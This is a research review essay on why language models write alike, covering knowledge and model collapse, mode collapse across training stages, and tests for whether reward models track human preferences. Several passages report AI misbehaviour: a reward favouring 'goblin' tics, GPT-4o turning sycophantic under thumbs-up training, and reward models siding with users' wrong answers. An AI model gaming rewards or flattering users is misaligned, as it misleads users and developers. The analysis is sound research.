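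In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe another way AI could reduce shared knowledge, even if its answers aren't narrow. When people work out a decision for themselves, they add a little to what everyone knows. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes the reason to do this, so shared knowledge stops growing. According to the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, but very accurate AI can make them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a threshold, people have even less reason to learn, and shared knowledge keeps falling.

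*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but points out that Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends on how much less effort people make when AI improves, which they didn't measure. Their model also assumes that AI can't create general knowledge itself, an assumption that is increasingly hard to maintain. A simulation by Collins and colleagues, summarized in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), suggests a remedy. In a population that could learn from an AI, copying brought an overall gain when people could notice that a copied answer had failed and work out a better one themselves, but not when they simply accepted what they copied.

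### When AI text becomes training data

Models learn from the web, and people publish models' answers there, so a later model may learn from an earlier one. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. In an example Peterson reproduces, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive versions of a small model on text from the version before. When they prompted each version with a passage about medieval church architecture, the original model replied with muddled history, and the ninth generation replied with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

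Rare material usually disappears first. Suppose one in every 100 of a model's texts mentions a certain regional dish, and the next model trains only on 100 of those texts. The chance that none of them mentions the dish is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If none does, no later model will have any text to learn about the dish from. If developers instead add the new texts to the original human ones, the dish remains in the data and later models can still learn about it.

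Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the difference mathematically for bell curves. Each generation fits a curve to its data and then draws *n* new examples from it. If the new examples replace the old ones, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 examples per generation, it typically halves about every 69 generations. If the new examples join the old ones, the expected variance settles at this fraction of its original value:

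sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

For *n* = 100 this is about 98 per cent, however many generations follow. A language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, but the comparison shows why predictions of inevitable collapse often assume that developers discard the human data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research and concluded that developers could readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios.

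Keeping the original data doesn't preserve variety if a biased filter chooses the new data. Qiao and colleagues added a step that kept only the examples closest to a preferred ideal. The variance then fell towards zero, quickly at first and then more slowly, even though the original data stayed in the pool. They were thinking of hospitals and banks, which can check artificial records only against their own narrow sample of patients or customers. The mathematics also applies to filters based on taste, so if developers kept only the AI texts that best matched one idea of good writing, variety would shrink with every round. The proof doesn't cover filters that accept several different ideals.

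The loop can also operate without retraining. A model that searches the web may find pages it wrote, and *RAG Collapse* reports that its answers then become less varied. Wright and colleagues warn that the variety they gained from web pages could disappear if AI text comes to dominate the web. Human-written text doesn't always add new information to the training data either, since a person might base an article on ChatGPT's list of films.

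### The case for a common language

Specialists develop vocabularies that save them time and exclude outsiders. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can break down this barrier by restating every field's ideas in the same plain language. Ideas within each field may become more alike, but people can combine them with ideas from other fields, so overall variety could increase. In one of his examples, a city planner asks a model to explain underground fungal networks as if they were a transit system, and learns principles for routes that can survive a breakdown.

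Ghafouri cites an analysis of millions of journal articles, which found that the most influential papers combined mostly conventional sources with a few from distant fields. If unfamiliar language keeps researchers from finding those distant sources, a common style would help them. He also cites simulations in which AI agents made uniform content more varied and diverse content less varied. A group that already thinks alike may therefore benefit from a model that would narrow the range of ideas in a more mixed group.

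His theory estimates how many new combinations of ideas people produce by multiplying three things: how well the AI translates between fields, how much routine work it takes over, and how critically people select and rework its output. Because the factors multiply, a person who accepts every answer gets almost nothing new, however good the translation. In one set of experiments he cites, stories became less original when passed along chains of AI systems but more original when the chains included people. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people restored variety to AI stories when they revised them, but hardly any when they reviewed them.

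Ghafouri offers no new data for the theory. He expects people to accept the first fluent answer unless their expertise, employer or software pushes them not to. He also discusses the objection that translation strips out the limits and context that make an expert's idea work. The planner, for example, may not learn where the comparison between a city and a fungus fails. Ghafouri replies that people must restore that context, but the planner used the model because the biology was unfamiliar.

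A community becomes better connected when ideas travel through it more easily, and Zollman's work shows when that is a risk. A common language helps doctors adopt a clearly better treatment sooner. But if two treatments are nearly equal and the evidence is thin, an early mistake spreads just as quickly, and doctors would not stop it by writing it up in different styles. They would be safer if some of them kept testing the other treatment until the evidence was strong enough to decide between the two.

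## Why does training make models write alike?

A base model learns from text by millions of people, who have compared time to thieves, healers, candles and much else. When asked for a metaphor for time, the assistant that developers build from that model usually chooses a river. Researchers disagree about which step of training makes the other comparisons rare. Some blame the preferences of the people who rate answers, or the way training turns a reward into probabilities. Others blame earlier steps, such as fine-tuning on example answers, or the web text itself.

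### A taste for the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and that they judge easily read text to be truer and better. A rater who sees two equally good metaphors may therefore choose the familiar one. Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer *y* as

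r(*y*) = q(*y*) + α ln p₀(*y*)

Here q is the answer's true quality, α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and p₀ is the probability that a reference model assigns to the answer. The reference model is the version from which this stage of training starts, and p₀ is used to measure how typical the answer is.

Developers don't let the model chase this reward freely, because it could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so training maximizes

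(average reward) − β × KL(p, p₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(*y*)/p₀(*y*)) over the model's own answers. It is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they part, and β sets how much this costs. The best possible model for this objective has a known form, in which ∝ means "proportional to":

p(*y*) ∝ p₀(*y*) × e^(r(*y*)/β)

Putting the raters' reward into this formula turns the term α ln p₀ into an extra power of p₀:

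p(*y*) ∝ p₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(*y*)/β)

Among equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so only the power of p₀ matters. Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 40 per cent of answers, to a thief and a healer in 20 per cent each, and to a candle and a sculptor in 10 per cent each. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes of the shares are 0.064, 0.008, 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001, which add up to 0.082. Dividing each by that total gives the river about 78 per cent, the thief and the healer 10 per cent each, and the candle and the sculptor 1 per cent each. The effective number of ideas falls from 4.4 to 2.1, even though all five are equally good. A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would just match the raters' taste more closely.

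To look for this taste in real ratings, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the public HelpSteer collection. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness score. The answer that a base model found more predictable tended to score higher for helpfulness. The team estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Raters favoured an answer about 59 per cent of the time when it was one standard deviation more predictable than the other. In four more collections, the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the collection and the model used to measure predictability. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those four, so not all of these results reflect human taste.

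The answers in each pair were matched on correctness but not on clarity or relevance. Clear answers may be both more predictable and more helpful, so part of α may measure quality.

The estimates don't determine the exponent either. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the team fitted α to the average log-probability per token. If β is 0.05, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 12.4, which would leave almost nothing but the river. But for answers of 100 tokens, the estimate has to be divided by 100. The exponent is then only 1.1, which would raise the river's share from 40 to about 43 per cent. For ten-token metaphors, the exponent would be 2.1 and the river's share about 64 per cent, if raters judge one-liners as they judge longer answers. The bias is probably real, but its effect on a finished assistant could be large or slight.

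### What an accurate reward does

Output can also narrow when raters have no bias at all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare two answers, A and B:

p(A)/p(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose the reward equals true quality, and A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.8. If β is 0.05, the exponent (0.1/β) is 2, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4. If A and B were equally common before training, they end up at 88 and 12 per cent. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of a weak penalty, the factor is e^100 and B effectively disappears.

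As with the café owners who all get the single best plan, no one user loses by this, but the group loses its variety.

But if two answers earn exactly the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the reference model. Automatic checks produce many such ties, because every correct answer passes. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 60 per cent of the time and by another 3 per cent of the time, and fails on the rest. Removing the failures leaves the methods at about 95 and 5 per cent. Weakening the penalty doesn't change this split, so the rarer method can't catch up, however good it is. If raters preferred the familiar method, though, the rarer one would fall further behind.

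These formulas describe the end point of ideal training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path towards it when the aim is simply to raise the average reward. Write *a* for an answer's reward minus the model's current average. In their simplified model, the log of the ratio between two answers changes at the rate

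p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B

A model learns only from answers it produces, so common answers have more influence on it. Suppose 40 per cent of its answers are A and 20 per cent are B, both of which are correct and earn a reward of 1. The other 40 per cent are wrong and earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so *a* is 0.4 for both correct answers. The ratio changes at 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, in A's favour. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1 per cent, the equation gives A a lead over B of about eight to one, up from two to one, although A never earned a higher reward than B.

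Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their equation supports. If every answer is equally good from the start, each reward equals the average and training changes nothing. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also pulls the ratio back towards two to one, though they point out that it has to be tuned to offset the pressure towards collapse. The equation also gives each answer a separate score, whereas a language model's answers share parameters.

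Their experiments show the effect in working systems. In a simple grid game, two end points gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. A widely used algorithm called GRPO found both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time. The team also trained language models on puzzles with many valid solutions. On puzzles about cause and effect, the model trained with ordinary GRPO found 16 per cent of the valid solutions. When the team divided the reward for each answer by how often that answer came up, the trained model found 44 per cent, which supports their explanation.

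### Which stage loses the variety?

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements count against raters or rewards being the main cause, because most of the loss in variety came before preference training began. They had each version of Tülu 3 70B continue poems and scored variety as one minus the average cosine similarity. Variety fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, about seven-tenths of the total loss, and then to 10.8 per cent after preference optimization.

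Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the stages more closely in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the model at each stage along with its training data. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value. Each version answered each prompt 16 times.

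The versions belong to three lines. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other models. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and trained on about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources, including several GPT models. Both then went through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning and preference optimization and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in variety of meaning, in percentage points of the base model's level.

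| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Instruct ended up 38 points below the base model in variety, but its fine-tuning began from a version that was already 62 points below. The broader data therefore restored some variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data matter more than the method. Their evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included written-out reasoning.

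Preference optimization can narrow a model considerably. It removed more than a third of the diversity that Instruct still had, but little from Think, which had little left. Human raters' taste can't be the whole reason, since some of Instruct's preference pairs came from a GPT judge.

RL-Zero's 93 per cent is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning must destroy variety, especially as Olmo 3's recipe has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. But RL-Zero also improved less than Think. Its versions solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with Think's 93 per cent, and an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only half the time. The versions trained on code, where an answer either passes or fails, lost the most variety. Longer training on pass-or-fail rewards might reduce it further.

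### More words, fewer ideas

The Olmo 3 results also show that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues counted the distinct word sequences in each set of answers, relative to the number expected by chance. For stories, this score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In terms of meaning, sixteen stories from the base model were equivalent to about seven different ones, and sixteen from Think to fewer than three.

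After training, the wording became more varied while the stories grew more alike in meaning, which is the opposite of what the cosmetic view predicts. The rise in varied wording may be partly an artefact of sampling at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures. The score for varied wording also fell again on nearly every task during the final reinforcement learning stage. Neither point explains the growing similarity in meaning. An AI judge still preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, so each reader probably got a better story, though readers as a group got fewer kinds of story.

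A model's answers can also become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, which is an improvement. To separate this effect from a loss of variety among good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety twice on tasks with checkable answers, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones. The part of the drop that also appears among the correct answers reflects a narrower range of good answers.

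| Task | Share of the fall that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as a format | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Basic Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The figures for code may understate the narrowing. Think's correct programs were more alike in structure than those of the base model and RL-Zero. Answers can't be separated into correct and incorrect in this way for stories or questions of value, because no test can identify the wrong ones.

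Narrowing among right answers reduces the benefit of voting, which here means taking the most common of 16 answers from a model. If the model's mistakes vary, voting cancels many of them out, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. On the school mathematics problems, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the models repeated the same misconceptions and their errors no longer cancelled out.

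Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Turning off this reasoning lowered accuracy but restored almost no variety, so the format probably explains little of the sameness. Stories did become slightly more varied, which is consistent with Parikh's finding that most models choose less conventional words without reasoning.

### Does fine-tuning always narrow a model?

Other model families also changed most at fine-tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how predictable short stories written by two models at each training stage were to an unrelated base model. For the Zephyr family, perplexity (lower means more predictable) fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 at fine-tuning and was 5.0 after preference optimization. For OLMo-2, it went from 6.8 to 5.7 and then 5.9. Preference optimization thus made the stories slightly less predictable, which is evidence against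 raters' taste for typical text being the main cause. But the stories became even more predictable to each family's own trained model after that stage, so preference optimization seems to have added habits particular to the family on top of a general chatbot style. The study used only ten prompts and small models.

Studies disagree about which stage of training makes models write alike. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimization reduced it. After post-training, 40 to 79 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions got answers that all meant the same thing. That is partly welcome, since many of those questions have one right answer.

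The disagreement makes more sense if fine-tuning can either raise or lower variety. It rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its data, so if 40 per cent of the examples answer a question with a river, the best-fitting model names a river 40 per cent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves a limit on how far the model's variety can differ from the data's, measured by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. The difference between the model's chance and the data's is at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1.

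They then fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from a model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers in three of the four models. With enough human examples, all four came close to the human rate. When models were fine-tuned on human-written programs, some started out more varied than people and others less, and the training moved both groups towards the human level.

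A survey supplies many people's answers to each question. But Think's examples came from two models with related training, so a model that copied them accurately was bound to give a narrow range of answers. In that case, the narrowness came from the models that wrote the examples, and earlier assistants increasingly fill that role. If raters' preferences shaped those assistants, the same preferences could influence a new model through its fine-tuning data, even if no rater saw the new model's answers.

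### Were the favourites there already?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out preferences the base model already had. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended requests to four models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families at each stage of post-training. After fine-tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only slightly. Largely the same requests produced the most uniform answers at each stage, and the answers converged in both wording and meaning from fine-tuning onwards.

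To test whether the models had learned their favourites from the examples, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [something]" but left out the test's five topics and the comparisons models usually make for them. The model still showed clear favourites for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, but not for hope.

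The team next added one metaphor for each topic. When this was the metaphor the model already used most, it rose to between 48 and 92 per cent of answers. When it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1 to 12 per cent. Deliberately odd metaphors had no effect. A model given "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon" still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers.

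Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it. Their results qualify this, because the odd metaphor for time took hold once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Developers fine-tune on millions of examples, which could easily repeat an idea that often. The experiment covered only one base model and five topics.

Their last test involved no training. When they prompted base models with "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." at the start made Llama 3.1 compare time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 per cent of its answers, and Qwen3 did the same in 76 per cent.

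A base model can therefore be varied overall but narrow when it writes as an assistant. It compares time to many things across all the texts it might be continuing, such as diaries, sermons and jokes, but to only a few once the prompt indicates a helpful assistant. Post-training fixes the model in that one role, which could remove much of its variety even if the reward isn't faulty. So a gap in variety between a base model and the assistant trained from it is weaker evidence for the faulty-training view than it seemed, because the gap may show only that the assistant no longer imitates other writers.

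The source may not be human writing. Recent web text contains many chatbot answers, which often follow phrases like "Sure! Happy to help." A base model trained on them may be imitating earlier assistants, including the effects of whatever narrowed their style. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this in Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge. They didn't examine the models' training text, though a preliminary check suggested that the frequency of a comparison in that text doesn't predict convergence on its own.

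### Why rival models agree

The explanations differ most in what they imply about models from different companies. The feedback that Sinha and colleagues describe can lead a model that slightly favours one answer to give only that answer, but it doesn't determine which answer the model favours at first. Models that began with different favourites would end up further apart. The feedback can produce the same answer across companies only if the models share a starting point, which similar web text could provide. A preference for typical text also needs a shared starting point, since it strengthens whatever the reference model already favours. Both mechanisms would tend to preserve the order of the answers below the top one, which fits Parikh's finding that models that avoid the usual answer mostly share a second choice.

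But web text can't account for all of the agreement. Two of the three base models that Fortier and colleagues tested preferred the thief, while the assistants that Schaeffer and colleagues studied overwhelmingly chose the river. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something after the first stage of training makes models more alike. One likely cause is fine-tuning on one another's answers, which would pass on specific choices as well as a general narrowness. Another is that raters in different companies share the same tastes.

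The early stages of training appear to contribute more to the loss of variety than they do in Zhang and colleagues' account. Most of the measured loss occurs during fine-tuning, and later stages then make the model's already likely answers even more likely. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is consistent with this. Asking a model for several answers with their probabilities recovers some of the lost variety, so preference training can't have erased it all.

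A direct test would first train copies of one base model to answer the same questions, using answers written by many people for some copies and by a single assistant for others. Half of each group would then get preference training on ordinary ratings, and half on ratings adjusted to remove the bonus for familiar text. If the copies trained on many people's answers stayed varied until they were trained on the ordinary ratings, the raters' preferences would be the cause. If those copies became less varied as soon as they began to answer like assistants, the cause would lie in the base model.

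## Is convergence a sign that the reward signal has failed?

A narrow style doesn't prove reward-signal collapse, in which a reward responds to surface markers instead of what people value, because other causes can produce the same style. Olmo 3's Think line lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, before any reward was used, and even an accurate reward narrows output by magnifying small differences in score.

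A reward can also work on some answers and fail on others. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated bonus for tidy formatting. Early in training, quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the bonus 0.5. If the two are independent, quality accounts for 4/(4 + 0.25), or 94 per cent, of the variance in scores. Training then removes the bad answers, so the standard deviation of quality drops to 0.25, while the bonus varies as much as before. Quality now accounts for only 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.25), or 20 per cent. Although the reward model has not changed, further training on its scores mostly reinforces formatting.

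### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a reward that favoured a surface marker. In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but this caused little alarm.

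The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation led to "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average. Nerdy's instructions called for playful language and described the world as strange, which explains some of the mentions.

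To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited.

That figure is the share of datasets in which answers mentioning creatures scored higher, and it doesn't show how much higher. Answers with a goblin in them were probably also more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so the goblin may not account for the whole difference. Replacing the goblin with a plainer image and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself raised the score.

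The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A model uses the same parameters in every setting, so training in one setting can change its answers in others. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

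The company retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

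### What a tic can reveal

The goblin example supports part of the argument for treating style as a symptom. A harmless quirk led developers to a mistake in a reward. By then, the mistake had outlasted the personality and the model it started in.

*the goblins are the paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and concludes that the leaks people miss are probably much more common than the ones they notice. It argues that people noticed this habit only because it was a single noun, which a text search can find. A reward could just as easily change a model's formatting, its confidence or the way it frames an ambiguous question, and nobody would have a word to search for. Conspicuous errors are easier to find, but the post doesn't count the others, so it can't show how much more common they are.

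The goblins are also a poor guide to the convergence that Jiang and colleagues measured. A mistake in one company's reward should make its models less like its rivals', unless the rivals train on its outputs. Goblins are also an unusual choice, whereas models from many developers agree on common ones, such as a river for time or an oak for a tree. A preference for familiar text would have discouraged the goblins. So a faulty reward can cause one tic while fine-tuning data or web text causes another.

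It is unclear whether harmful traits spread in the same way, and OpenAI's investigation can't settle the question because it tracked words. An answer that mentions a goblin is otherwise good, so it could enter the fine-tuning data without anyone objecting. Developers would probably catch dangerous advice more often, since they look for it, but unwarranted confidence might go unnoticed as easily as the mentions of goblins did.

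### Do rewards follow human ratings?

A more direct way to look for a failed reward is to compare its scores with people's. Jiang and colleagues did this with their 31,250 human ratings. For each of 50 open-ended requests, people rated 15 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers, with 25 people judging each answer or pair. The team then scored the same answers with six reward models and four AI judges.

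The table shows how well three of these graders matched people's average preferences between two answers. A correlation of 1 means the grader ranked the pairs in the same order as people did, and 0 means its scores were unrelated to theirs.

| Grader | All 500 pairs | The 65% closest in quality | The 65% most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
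| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Jiang and colleagues take the falls in the last two columns as a sign that graders handle equally good or disputed answers badly. But part of each fall would occur even with a perfect grader. Suppose individual ratings of an answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.2. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect grader's scores would correlate with the averages at √(0.25/0.29), or 0.93. If the answers are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation drops to √(0.01/0.05), or 0.45. The disputed pairs have a similar problem, because when people split evenly there is hardly a preferred answer to predict.

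This explanation doesn't apply to the first column, where the correlation of 0.24 is low. Scores based only on perplexity, from 56 ordinary language models, all did better than GPT-4o's verdicts, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46. These graders date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be closer to people's ratings. But the results show that a well-regarded grader can be a poor guide to what people like when a request has many good answers.

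Better predictions wouldn't restore the variety, because the reward averages the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a perfectly accurate reward scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training uses a penalty β of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/0.05), which is more than 3,000. The answer that 40 per cent of people prefer almost disappears, even though the reward is accurate.

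### When readers like the result

Perhaps the reward is doing what developers built it to do. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that models produce kitsch, work that looks like art but aims at mass appeal. Following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, they say kitsch calls up stock emotions, uses a competent but conventional form, and adds little to what its audience already feels about the subject. They argue that predicting the next token favours conventional form, and that training on human preferences rewards whatever most people like.

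They tested this with ten very short stories from the winners of a fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story of about the same length from the premise alone. In a pilot study, readers split almost evenly over which story in each pair was kitschier, because they meant different things by the word. In the main study, 101 readers first picked one of four definitions of kitsch, then chose the kitschier story in each pair and the one they enjoyed more, without knowing that a model had written any of them.

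Overall, readers voted the model's story kitschier 59.5 per cent of the time and more enjoyable 67 per cent of the time. The table's last two columns give the estimated chance that a reader enjoyed the model's story more, depending on which story that reader found kitschier.

| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | Found the model's story kitschier | Enjoyed the model's story more, if the human story was kitschier | Enjoyed the model's story more, if it was kitschier |
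|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |

Finding a story kitschy didn't make most readers like it less. Those who defined kitsch as easy reading liked the model's story more when they found it kitschier. The exception was the group that defined kitsch as bad art, for whom calling a story kitsch was close to saying they disliked it.

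The study didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show that preference training made the stories kitschy. The premises may also have contributed. One original opens with a man drinking on a park bench and only gradually reveals what he has lost. GPT-4o's premise for it already contained the phrase "heartbreaking guilt and despair", and in its new story the father has his dead daughter's stuffed lion and resolves at the end to change. The percentages are rough because they come from ten pairs and one model from 2024, but they are enough to show that generic prose isn't by itself a sign that the reward has stopped reflecting what readers prefer.

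### Is pleasing raters the right target?

Readers' enjoyment is a sensible thing to reward in a bedtime story. Klinge and colleagues warn against making it the only criterion for art, which may also need to disturb readers or hold up on a second reading. The competition's jury presumably looked for more than easy enjoyment when it chose the human stories. A reward model trained on the jury's choices might favour different stories from one trained on the 101 readers' choices, and each could accurately predict its own raters' choices.

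People's ratings may also differ from what they say they want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to them in an AI's answers, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey hadn't asked about, predicted the ratings at least as well as the text measures the researchers had designed to capture the seven qualities.

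That looks like evidence that surface features sway raters, but the text measures may be flawed. People who cared more about a quality did favour answers from models that other participants considered strong on it. Half of the answers were also about 57 words or shorter, and at that length a few more words may be useful. Chen and colleagues found that specific comments were more informative than general priorities. People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight in their ratings. A developer who wants to know whether users like long answers would do better to ask about length than whether they value helpfulness.

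Flattery is a clearer case of a bad target. According to the blog post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, GPT-4o became sycophantic because OpenAI had trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company had to withdraw an update that made the model too sycophantic. If that account is right, the reward measured approval accurately, but people sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them.

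Reward models can have the same weakness on plain questions of fact. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each got right when nobody suggested an answer. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the models favoured it 24 to 63 per cent of the time.

Ratings also leave out sameness across answers, because a rater judges one answer or compares two. A rater who enjoys a story about a grieving father can't report on the rating form that it is the model's fortieth such story that day. A reward signal can therefore predict ratings perfectly and still miss something people value. Developers would have to measure variety across many answers and reward it separately.

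### Telling a failed reward from an accurate one

Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time and watching both the reward and human readers.

| What researchers do | If the reward has failed | If the reward is accurate but output is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Change the style and keep the content | The score changes but readers' ratings don't | The score and the ratings change together, or neither changes |
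| Improve the content and keep the style | The score barely changes | The score rises |
| Continue training | The score rises while readers' ratings fall | Both rise, or both level off |
| Score different answers that readers like equally | Some answers lead by a wide margin | The scores are close |

For the first check, *DynaCF* (2026) starts with a pair of answers in which people preferred one. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize its formatting, length, tone or stock phrases, keeps the content, and leaves the other answer alone. If R is the reward model's score, the lead before and after the rewrite is

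m = R(preferred) − R(rejected)

m′ = R(rewritten) − R(rejected)

If an answer leads a competing answer by m points in its original style and by m′ points after it is restyled, the absolute difference between m and m′ measures how sensitive the reward model is to style. A negative m′ means the preference has flipped. For example, if a bulleted answer leads by 1.5 points but trails by 0.2 when written in plain paragraphs, the sensitivity is 1.7 and the answer won because of its bullets.

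*SteerRM* (2026) applies the same idea to formatting alone by scoring matched versions of an answer with and without Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) suggests other features to vary, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and words repeated from the question. People should rate the rewritten versions too, because a reward that favours a feature is sometimes correct, as when bullets make a recipe easier to follow.

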